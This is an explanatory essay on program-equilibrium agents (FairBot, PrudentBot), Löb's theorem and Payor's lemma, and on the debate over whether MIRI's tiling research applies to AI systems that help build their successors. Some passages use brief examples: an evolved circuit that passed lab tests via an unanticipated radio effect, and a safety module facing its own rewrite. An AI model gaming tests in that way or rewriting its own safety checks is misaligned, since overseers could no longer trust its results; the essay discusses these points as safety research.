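Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first proved, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves C, FairBot cooperates, so PA ⊢ □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

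The two programs don't have to be identical. Let A now stand for "the first program cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A, because each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
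5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The statement C, that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, is equivalent to its own provability. Like Henkin's sentence, it is therefore provable by Löb's theorem. An agent that wants to trust its successor can't prove "if this is provable, it is true" about an arbitrary safety claim, but FairBot's code makes the corresponding statement about its own cooperation true.

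The result depends on which statement the programs try to prove. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, although each looks more generous than FairBot. This is because PA proves "if it is provable that both programs defect, then both defect", so by Löb's theorem PA also proves that both defect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) includes the same proof for agents whose policies take other agents' policies as input. It concludes that both FairBots cooperate if the theory they use is sound. They cooperate even if it isn't, because each acts on the existence of a proof, but they need soundness to avoid cooperating with other programs that defect. Suppose a FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and meets a program that cooperates only if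 PA is inconsistent. The FairBot proves that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates, and the opponent defects.

Barasz and colleagues point out that such a FairBot still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *consistent*. The two theories contradict each other, but the proof needs only PA, which both contain.

Programs can also cooperate without both relying on proofs. Consider a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs cooperate with each other because their nested simulations eventually reach one that cooperates outright, and the others copy it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines how different kinds of cooperative programs fare against each other. FairBot and the copying program, for example, both cooperate. If PA proves that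 the copying program is sure to cooperate, FairBot cooperates, and then the copying program is sure to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves the copying program is sure to cooperate, so FairBot cooperates and the copying program does too.

### A program that exploits unconditional cooperators

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot would get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others, and the virus can stay mild or mutate and put that person in hospital. One can assign payoffs that make this a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return for its staying mild.

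Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets the condition, but proving this requires the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent, and PA alone can't rule that out.

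PrudentBot also passes its own second condition, for the same reason. PA can verify that these proofs exist, so whenever PrudentBot meets FairBot or another PrudentBot, only the first condition remains open. The argument for two FairBots then applies, and both programs cooperate. The programs in the left-hand column score as follows:

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
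|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program's choice depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's behaviour towards it. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates back. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to treat both the same way.

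All these programs are modal agents, which means that a formula of provability logic describes how each one behaves. That logic is decidable, so a computer can work out what any two of them will do, and two members of the team wrote a program to check the results.

No program, including PrudentBot, is best against every opponent, because an opponent can single out one program and defect only against it. Even among modal agents there is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that PA proves cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against programs that sensibly defect against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues think one is unlikely to meet TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal way to exclude it. Modal agents also have limited predictive power, so each can fail to predict what a sufficiently complicated opponent will do and miss a chance to cooperate.

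They ask whether rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot dilemmas and answer, "In a word, no, not yet." The programs need completely reliable access to each other's code and possibly enormous amounts of computation. In games with several good outcomes, the programs would still have to agree on which to aim for.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot checks whether PA has a proof of any length, which no real program can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, considers FairBotₖ, which looks only at proofs of up to k characters. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies of it would do. All of them, like Critch himself, got it wrong at first, either predicting that the copies would defect or giving an invalid argument that they would cooperate.

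Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most *k* characters. The usual proof of Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly to □ₖ, because its steps make proofs longer. Combining an *a*-character proof of "if φ, then ψ" with a *b*-character proof of φ gives a proof of ψ with about *a* + *b* characters plus a constant. Proving that a short proof exists also takes more characters than the short proof itself. A program with a fixed limit on proof length might run out of space before it finishes the proof.

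Critch avoids this by proving a statement for all limits at once. Suppose p(k) is a statement about the number k, and PA proves for every k that

□ₖp(k) → p(k)

Then there is some number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k above K. The theorem assumes that encoding a proof doesn't make it too much longer, which Critch considers realistic. The argument works because one general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mostly means writing down k, which takes few characters even when k is huge. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has only 333 binary digits, so a program that may read proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ characters has ample room for such a proof. If p(k) is "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", it follows that the two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough.

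Critch extends this to any two programs that each cooperate when they find a short enough proof that the other cooperates. Their limits on proof length have to be large, and each program has to allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code. The theorem doesn't state how large K is. It also limits only the length of the proofs, not the time needed to find them, which can grow exponentially with proof length if the program tries one text after another.

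FairBot's cooperation raises the same question about suppositions as the two bills. FairBot cooperates only with programs that really do cooperate, so no program ever gets 3 points from it. Suppose two FairBots on separate computers are about to print their choices at the same moment. Someone who judges actions only by what they cause might think that the first could gain a point by printing "defect", because its output can no longer affect the other's. Critch rejects this reasoning as misplaced, because it requires supposing that the first program defects while the second still cooperates, which is logically impossible.

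### Payor's lemma

A result named after James Payor gives a shorter route to cooperation. It states that if PA ⊢ □(□E → E) → E, then PA ⊢ E. The proof is:

1. PA ⊢ E → (□E → E), a tautology.
2. PA ⊢ □E → □(□E → E), by P1 and P2 from line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(□E → E) → E, the assumption of the lemma.
4. PA ⊢ □E → E, from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ □(□E → E), by P1 from line 4.
6. PA ⊢ E, from lines 3 and 5.

Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, this one needs neither a self-referential sentence nor condition P3.

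Let E be the statement that both programs cooperate. Each program cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if it is provable that both cooperate, then both will. When two such programs meet, PA proves □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma both cooperate.

In PA, these programs behave just like ones that look for a proof of E, because □(□E → E) is equivalent to □E by Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma is more useful when □ means "at least 95% probable", and some researchers who work on tiling hope to use it there in place of Löb's theorem. Condition P2 fails for probabilities, since ψ may be only 90% probable when φ → ψ and φ are each 95% probable. Armstrong showed that Löb's theorem fails too. But the proof of Payor's lemma still works as long as the agents' theory proves both that its theorems have probability 1 and that ψ is at least as probable as φ whenever φ implies ψ.

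Suppose two programs share the same probabilities, and each cooperates if it is at least 95% sure of E, the statement that both cooperate. This rule doesn't determine what they do, because they could be sure of cooperating and cooperate, or be sure of defecting and defect. If each instead cooperates when it is at least 95% sure of □E → E, the lemma guarantees that they cooperate.

However, this program has the serious weakness that it cooperates with DefectBot. Against DefectBot, it can prove that E is false, so E has probability 0. It can then prove that E is not at least 95% probable, which makes □E → E true because its "if" part is false. The program is therefore sure of □E → E and cooperates. The version that uses proofs avoids this only because PA can't prove that a false statement has no proof, as that would amount to proving its own consistency. One could also require the program to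 be 95% sure that both will cooperate, but then two such programs could again defect against each other.

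## Whether these results matter for the AI systems being built

MIRI's researchers studied the proof-based agents of the 2013 model in the hope of learning something that also applies to other kinds of reasoners. Nobody proposed these agents as a design for real AI systems. Critics have doubted since 2013 that the findings apply to other reasoners, and in 2024 MIRI parted with the team that worked on these problems.

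### The argument for starting with logic

The case for studying logic as preparation for AI safety has four premises:

1. An AI that improves itself or builds a successor has to judge whether the new version will be trustworthy.
2. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, even for an ideal reasoner with far more computing power than any real one.
3. Logic has the best-developed tools for describing reasoners that reason about themselves.
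4. Any satisfactory account will have to deal with the difficulties that appear in logic.

If all four are true, simple models in logic are a sensible way to prepare for systems that nobody can build yet.

Soares and Fallenstein support this with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but a chess position doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches every possible continuation. No computer can complete that search, but it explains what practical chess programs approximate and why their shortcuts might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence, including for agents that judge smarter agents.

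They also argued that people can't safely leave such problems to AI systems. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a capable system for better approximations to it. Someone without the theory could ask only for good ways to adjust their confidence, and would have no clear standard for judging the answer. Asking an AI how to recognise a trustworthy successor would be similarly risky before knowing what a correct answer would look like.

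None of this requires the Löbian obstacle itself to be dangerous. In the online discussion of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky denied that the obstacle was a top-priority threat. He valued it as a precise example of how standard methods fail when a reasoner reasons about itself. But he expected failures of this general kind to be disastrous, because they could change an AI's goals when it modifies itself. Christiano, who had helped refine the paper's ideas, described his own views as less extreme.

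### Real agents will not act on proofs

The most common objection is that AI systems rely on rules of thumb and statistical patterns, so a theorem about proofs doesn't apply to them. It came up repeatedly in 2016, when Open Philanthropy asked eight outside experts and four of its own technical advisers to review recent MIRI papers anonymously.

One adviser expected Löb's theorem to cause little trouble in practice. The adviser thought that an AI that reasons with probabilities could judge its own reliability from evidence that people also use, such as how often it has been right, and that developers were unlikely to understand their systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with most of this. He wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic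 and need not resemble a theorem prover any more than people do. He used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for expressing claims like "this program outputs 7".

Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it is to make an AI safe when nobody has a principled understanding of its reasoning. He thought this was much harder than the advisers did. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI people build first.

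He did reject one version of the objection. He argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work, and that self-reference causes problems outside logic too. The results on logical induction support him only in part. Self-referential sentences remain awkward for a logical inductor, but the difficulty from Löb's theorem that gave the Löbian obstacle its name largely disappears.

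Another adviser suggested getting around the obstacle more simply, by giving an agent enough extra axioms for any finite chain of successors, or by letting it improve its components separately as long as each kept some fairly weak property. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the second approach and found that it didn't help. He said the first works in a sense, but he wanted to use the failures of agents that reason in arithmetic to find out what was missing from the theory of reasoning, not to run such agents.

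This reply makes the argument for logic depend heavily on the fourth premise. An engineer who wanted a billion successors could choose a theory that allows a billion and do no further work on the obstacle. Further study is worthwhile only if it reveals something about agents that don't use such theories. In comments written before the reviews, Yudkowsky predicted that the core of any technique people could eventually use in a safe AI would fit into three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts of MIRI's results would not carry over.

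### Developers might solve the problem anyway

During the 2013 discussion, a commenter asked for a plausible case in which Löb's theorem would cause an AI to make a mistake. Christiano gave the example of an agent that can earn $10 by destroying itself. If the agent can't conclude that its later decisions will be good, it has no reason to think its survival is worth more than $10.

The commenter pointed out that this agent still relies on proofs. Christiano agreed that real agents probably wouldn't use logic so naively, but he thought that switching to probabilities only weakened the proof that self-trust is impossible, without showing how self-trust could work. Logical induction later provided part of that explanation.

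The commenter also thought that developers might solve the problem during their ordinary work. Evolution produced people who can think about changing themselves without running into Löb's theorem, so AI research might produce machines that can too. Christiano answered that evolution also produced people who reason without formal logic, yet formal logic was still worth inventing. The commenter thought the two cases differed, because the argument from evolution implies that if an AI needs some form of self-trust to work, whoever builds a working AI will have found one. It doesn't imply that logic is useless.

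That is a good reply if the alternative is an AI that doesn't work. Christiano was more concerned that developers would build a powerful AI that works but not understand why. He suggested that people who knew nothing about proofs or probabilities might still build neural networks by trial and error, but would be worse at predicting what very powerful networks would do. The developers of today's language models know probability theory, but they still can't predict in detail what a model will do. This supports Christiano's concern, though it doesn't show that studying proof-based agents would have helped.

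### Checking a successor without trusting it

In another exchange that year, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on program verification, objected that people predict their own behaviour fairly well despite Löb's theorem. He also argued that engineers routinely prove things about programs even though no method works for every program.

Fallenstein replied that the second objection does not apply to the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle blocks only the argument that a successor is safe because it acts on proofs of safety. It does not involve judging every program.

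Steinhardt suggested a different argument, in which the agent divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and draws an arrow from one region to another if some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. In the chemical plant, the regions might be "low pressure", "normal", "high" and "over the limit". If no path of arrows leads from the plant's present region to "over the limit", the new controller is safe. A program can check this easily, and the agent doesn't have to trust its own theory to accept the result.

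This works well when the agent can describe what its successor will do. Fallenstein was thinking of a longer chain, in which the first AI builds a second, and so on up to a millionth that is far more intelligent and uses design principles the first doesn't understand. Nobody can describe in advance what that machine will do. One would have to argue that it is safe because a safe AI built it, and that this AI was safe for the same reason. Both the human designers and the first AI need this argument, and Löb's theorem prevents the AI from making it in the obvious way.

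They also disagreed about how much confidence is necessary. Fallenstein imagined a computer simulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that, with careful human reasoning, the simulation would either end up broken or with very different values, or realise that it couldn't be confident enough and stop. Steinhardt thought some more human-like form of reasoning would probably be safe enough. But his main complaint was that MIRI's argument was very abstract and that every concrete example he could think of pointed the other way. Fallenstein could describe simple logical agents that had the problem, but not a realistic AI that had it, because nobody knew how to write down a realistic AI of that kind.

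Another commenter gave the example of a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box, which also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that has more than a negligible chance of pressing the button, or whose effects it can't predict. Suppose the robot may also rewrite its own code, including the safety module. Would the module reject a faster sorting routine?

It wouldn't have to, because it could check that the new routine always gives the same result as the old one. A better safety module is a harder case, because if it could approve complicated plans that the old one can't analyse, the old one would have to rely on judgements it can't check. The old module vetoes whatever it can't predict, so it would presumably veto the new module. The puppy would stay safe, but the robot would never get better at judging plans. So a system can make many ordinary improvements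 without running into anything like the Löbian obstacle, which matters mainly for changes to the part of the system that does the judging.

### Whether testing is enough

One participant in the exchange argued that an agent could avoid proofs by running possible successors in a simulation and comparing what they do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment that gives a reason to distrust this approach. A program searched for a circuit that produces a steady oscillating signal, and one result used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The program would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its designers considered relevant.

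The circuit would have passed a test in that laboratory but could have failed in a room without computers. A capable AI might find many more solutions like this, which nobody thought to test for. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing, however extensive, should be combined with an explanation of *why* the system will keep working elsewhere.

But a proof isn't automatically a better explanation. If its axioms described the circuit but left out radio signals, they would be false of the real circuit, and the proof could be as misleading as the simulation. A proof covers every case its axioms allow, and a test can reveal something the axioms left out, so neither replaces the other.

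### Estimates of whether the work would transfer

Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded from the 2016 reviews that this research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. Before the reviews, Soares had given a 55% probability to an adviser rating the paper on HOL, which implemented part of model polymorphism, as "bad" in its importance for reducing those risks.

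In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed MIRI's wider effort to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making. The effort included logical uncertainty and decision theory as well as trust in successors. Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it. The most convincing version Dewey had was the quite general argument that, without a satisfactory description of how an AI should reason, designers will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic.

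Dewey accepted that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory. But he thought there was only about a 20% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe advanced AI, even if they did little other safety research. Taking other approaches into account, he lowered this to about 10%.

One reason was that Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an ideal AI had helped anyone to design or repair a real one. The best candidate was AIXI, an ideal learning agent that no computer can run. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

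He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. He thought MIRI's unusual style might have put them off, since he believed philosophers had neglected its good work on decision theory for similar reasons. But AI researchers had taken up other problems that MIRI promoted, such as how an AI can learn what people value, so he doubted that style explained everything.

The largest factor was a rival approach, in which an AI learns to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey relied on Christiano's argument that the AI doesn't need a perfect model of human wishes. Even a rough model would include people's wishes to be asked when the AI is in doubt and not to be manipulated, and an AI that respects those wishes gives people chances to correct its other mistakes.

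Soares replied that some small mistakes are very hard to correct later. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this still causes security problems. He didn't expect an AI's code to be free of bugs or proved safe, and he thought a serious design flaw would most likely produce an AI that didn't work. But he expected a theory of reasoning about long computations to be useful in the way probability theory is in machine learning, where people use it to design methods and understand why they work.

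Dewey's forecast about methods has held up better so far. Developers train today's language models on human writing and human judgements of the models' answers, much as he expected. This doesn't show whether such training will keep more capable systems safe. He still favoured some funding for MIRI's approach, because almost nobody else worked on it and he thought a 10% chance that it would be very useful was worth pursuing.

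### What became of the programme

MIRI's leaders eventually gave up on this research because they doubted it would succeed in time, a reason their critics hadn't emphasised. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and its new priority was to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and backed the team, but AI was now advancing so quickly that they doubted its work would produce significant results soon enough.

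They no longer believed there was time to move from simple models to realistic ones, which the argument for studying logic first had assumed. But they had not concluded that developers could do without a theory of trustworthy reasoning.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, announced in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been without a job for over a month. He continued to work on tiling, and later that year he knew of no other past contributor who was still working on it. Four students from a training programme helped him improve his latest paper. In a later request for support, he said he expected $100,000 from a single donor.

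Demski has also dropped much of the original approach. When a commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle was, he replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thought that results based on probability were strong enough, that their solutions were less suspicious, and that maximising expected value better described how agents behave. He would rather prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties, and keeps them when it changes itself, than require an agent to prove that each action is safe.

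He studies whole systems because, as Demski and colleagues explain, a desirable property usually doesn't tile by itself. An agent might keep a rule against opening a certain valve only because it predicts the effects of its changes to itself well. If it can replace its method of prediction with a worse one, it may lose the rule too. A tiling argument therefore has to cover every property it relies on.

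The commenter suggested the easier goal of building an AI that can become very capable but whose basic learning algorithm never changes. Current deep learning fits this description. Demski doubted that this would avoid the problem, because people who don't know what the algorithm has learned can't rule out that part of the resulting system tries to improve itself by other means.

Some work on the logical version continues. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that basic tiling works if an agent proves that there will be safety proofs, instead of proving safety directly. This approach is safe only if the theory behind the proofs is sound, as with the earlier proposal to check only that the successor acts on proofs.

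Since his theorem about updateless decision theory, Demski's work has moved closer to the situation in AI laboratories. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile of his work from a programme that trains AI safety researchers, describes a model with two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

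The self-trust theorem is about an inductor's trust in its *own* later prices, so it doesn't show that people should trust an AI's conclusions. Two logical inductors for PA will eventually agree about every statement that PA proves or refutes, but they can disagree forever about the rest. One of them might be practically certain that PA is inconsistent. People therefore need another reason to trust an AI's conclusions, even if it learns as well as any logical inductor.

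In another version of the MATS description, Demski starts with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself. He points out that evidence about intelligent agents is hard to generalise, because an agent can deliberately break a pattern that has always held. He also describes a more speculative project of guessing what practical advice a finished theory would give and testing those guesses on current AI systems. When he looked for collaborators in 2024, he thought tiling results were still a long way from giving non-obvious advice.

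### How AI now helps to build AI

AI systems now help produce their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic's documentation for two newer Claude models, which cites "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

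An AI system can write most of the code without deciding what to build. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though under human supervision. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. According to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

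These are the companies' own figures, and an independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

In the 2013 model, a single agent decides whether to build its successor and acts only on a proof. In AI laboratories, many people and AI systems contribute to the next model, and people decide whether to train and release it, relying mostly on tests. Claude can write part of the training code for its successor without having to conclude that the successor will be safe, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for Claude. It doesn't arise for the company either, because the company doesn't require a proof.

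Research systems that edit their own code are closer to the model, but they too use tests rather than proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that an agent with a high benchmark score will also produce good modifications later. So even without proofs, judging a successor includes judging how well it will choose its own successors.

The companies also have to decide how far to trust work that people can't check in full. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, so its estimate of how far AI has taken over AI development depends partly on an AI's judgement.

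In 2013 a member of MIRI's staff predicted that strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, almost exactly 15 years later. If such a system also chose which experiments to run and how to judge them, its human supervisors would have to approve its work without predicting it in detail, as the parent does in the 2013 model. But the parent knows the rule by which its successor chooses actions, and nobody has a comparable description of how a language model chooses its own.
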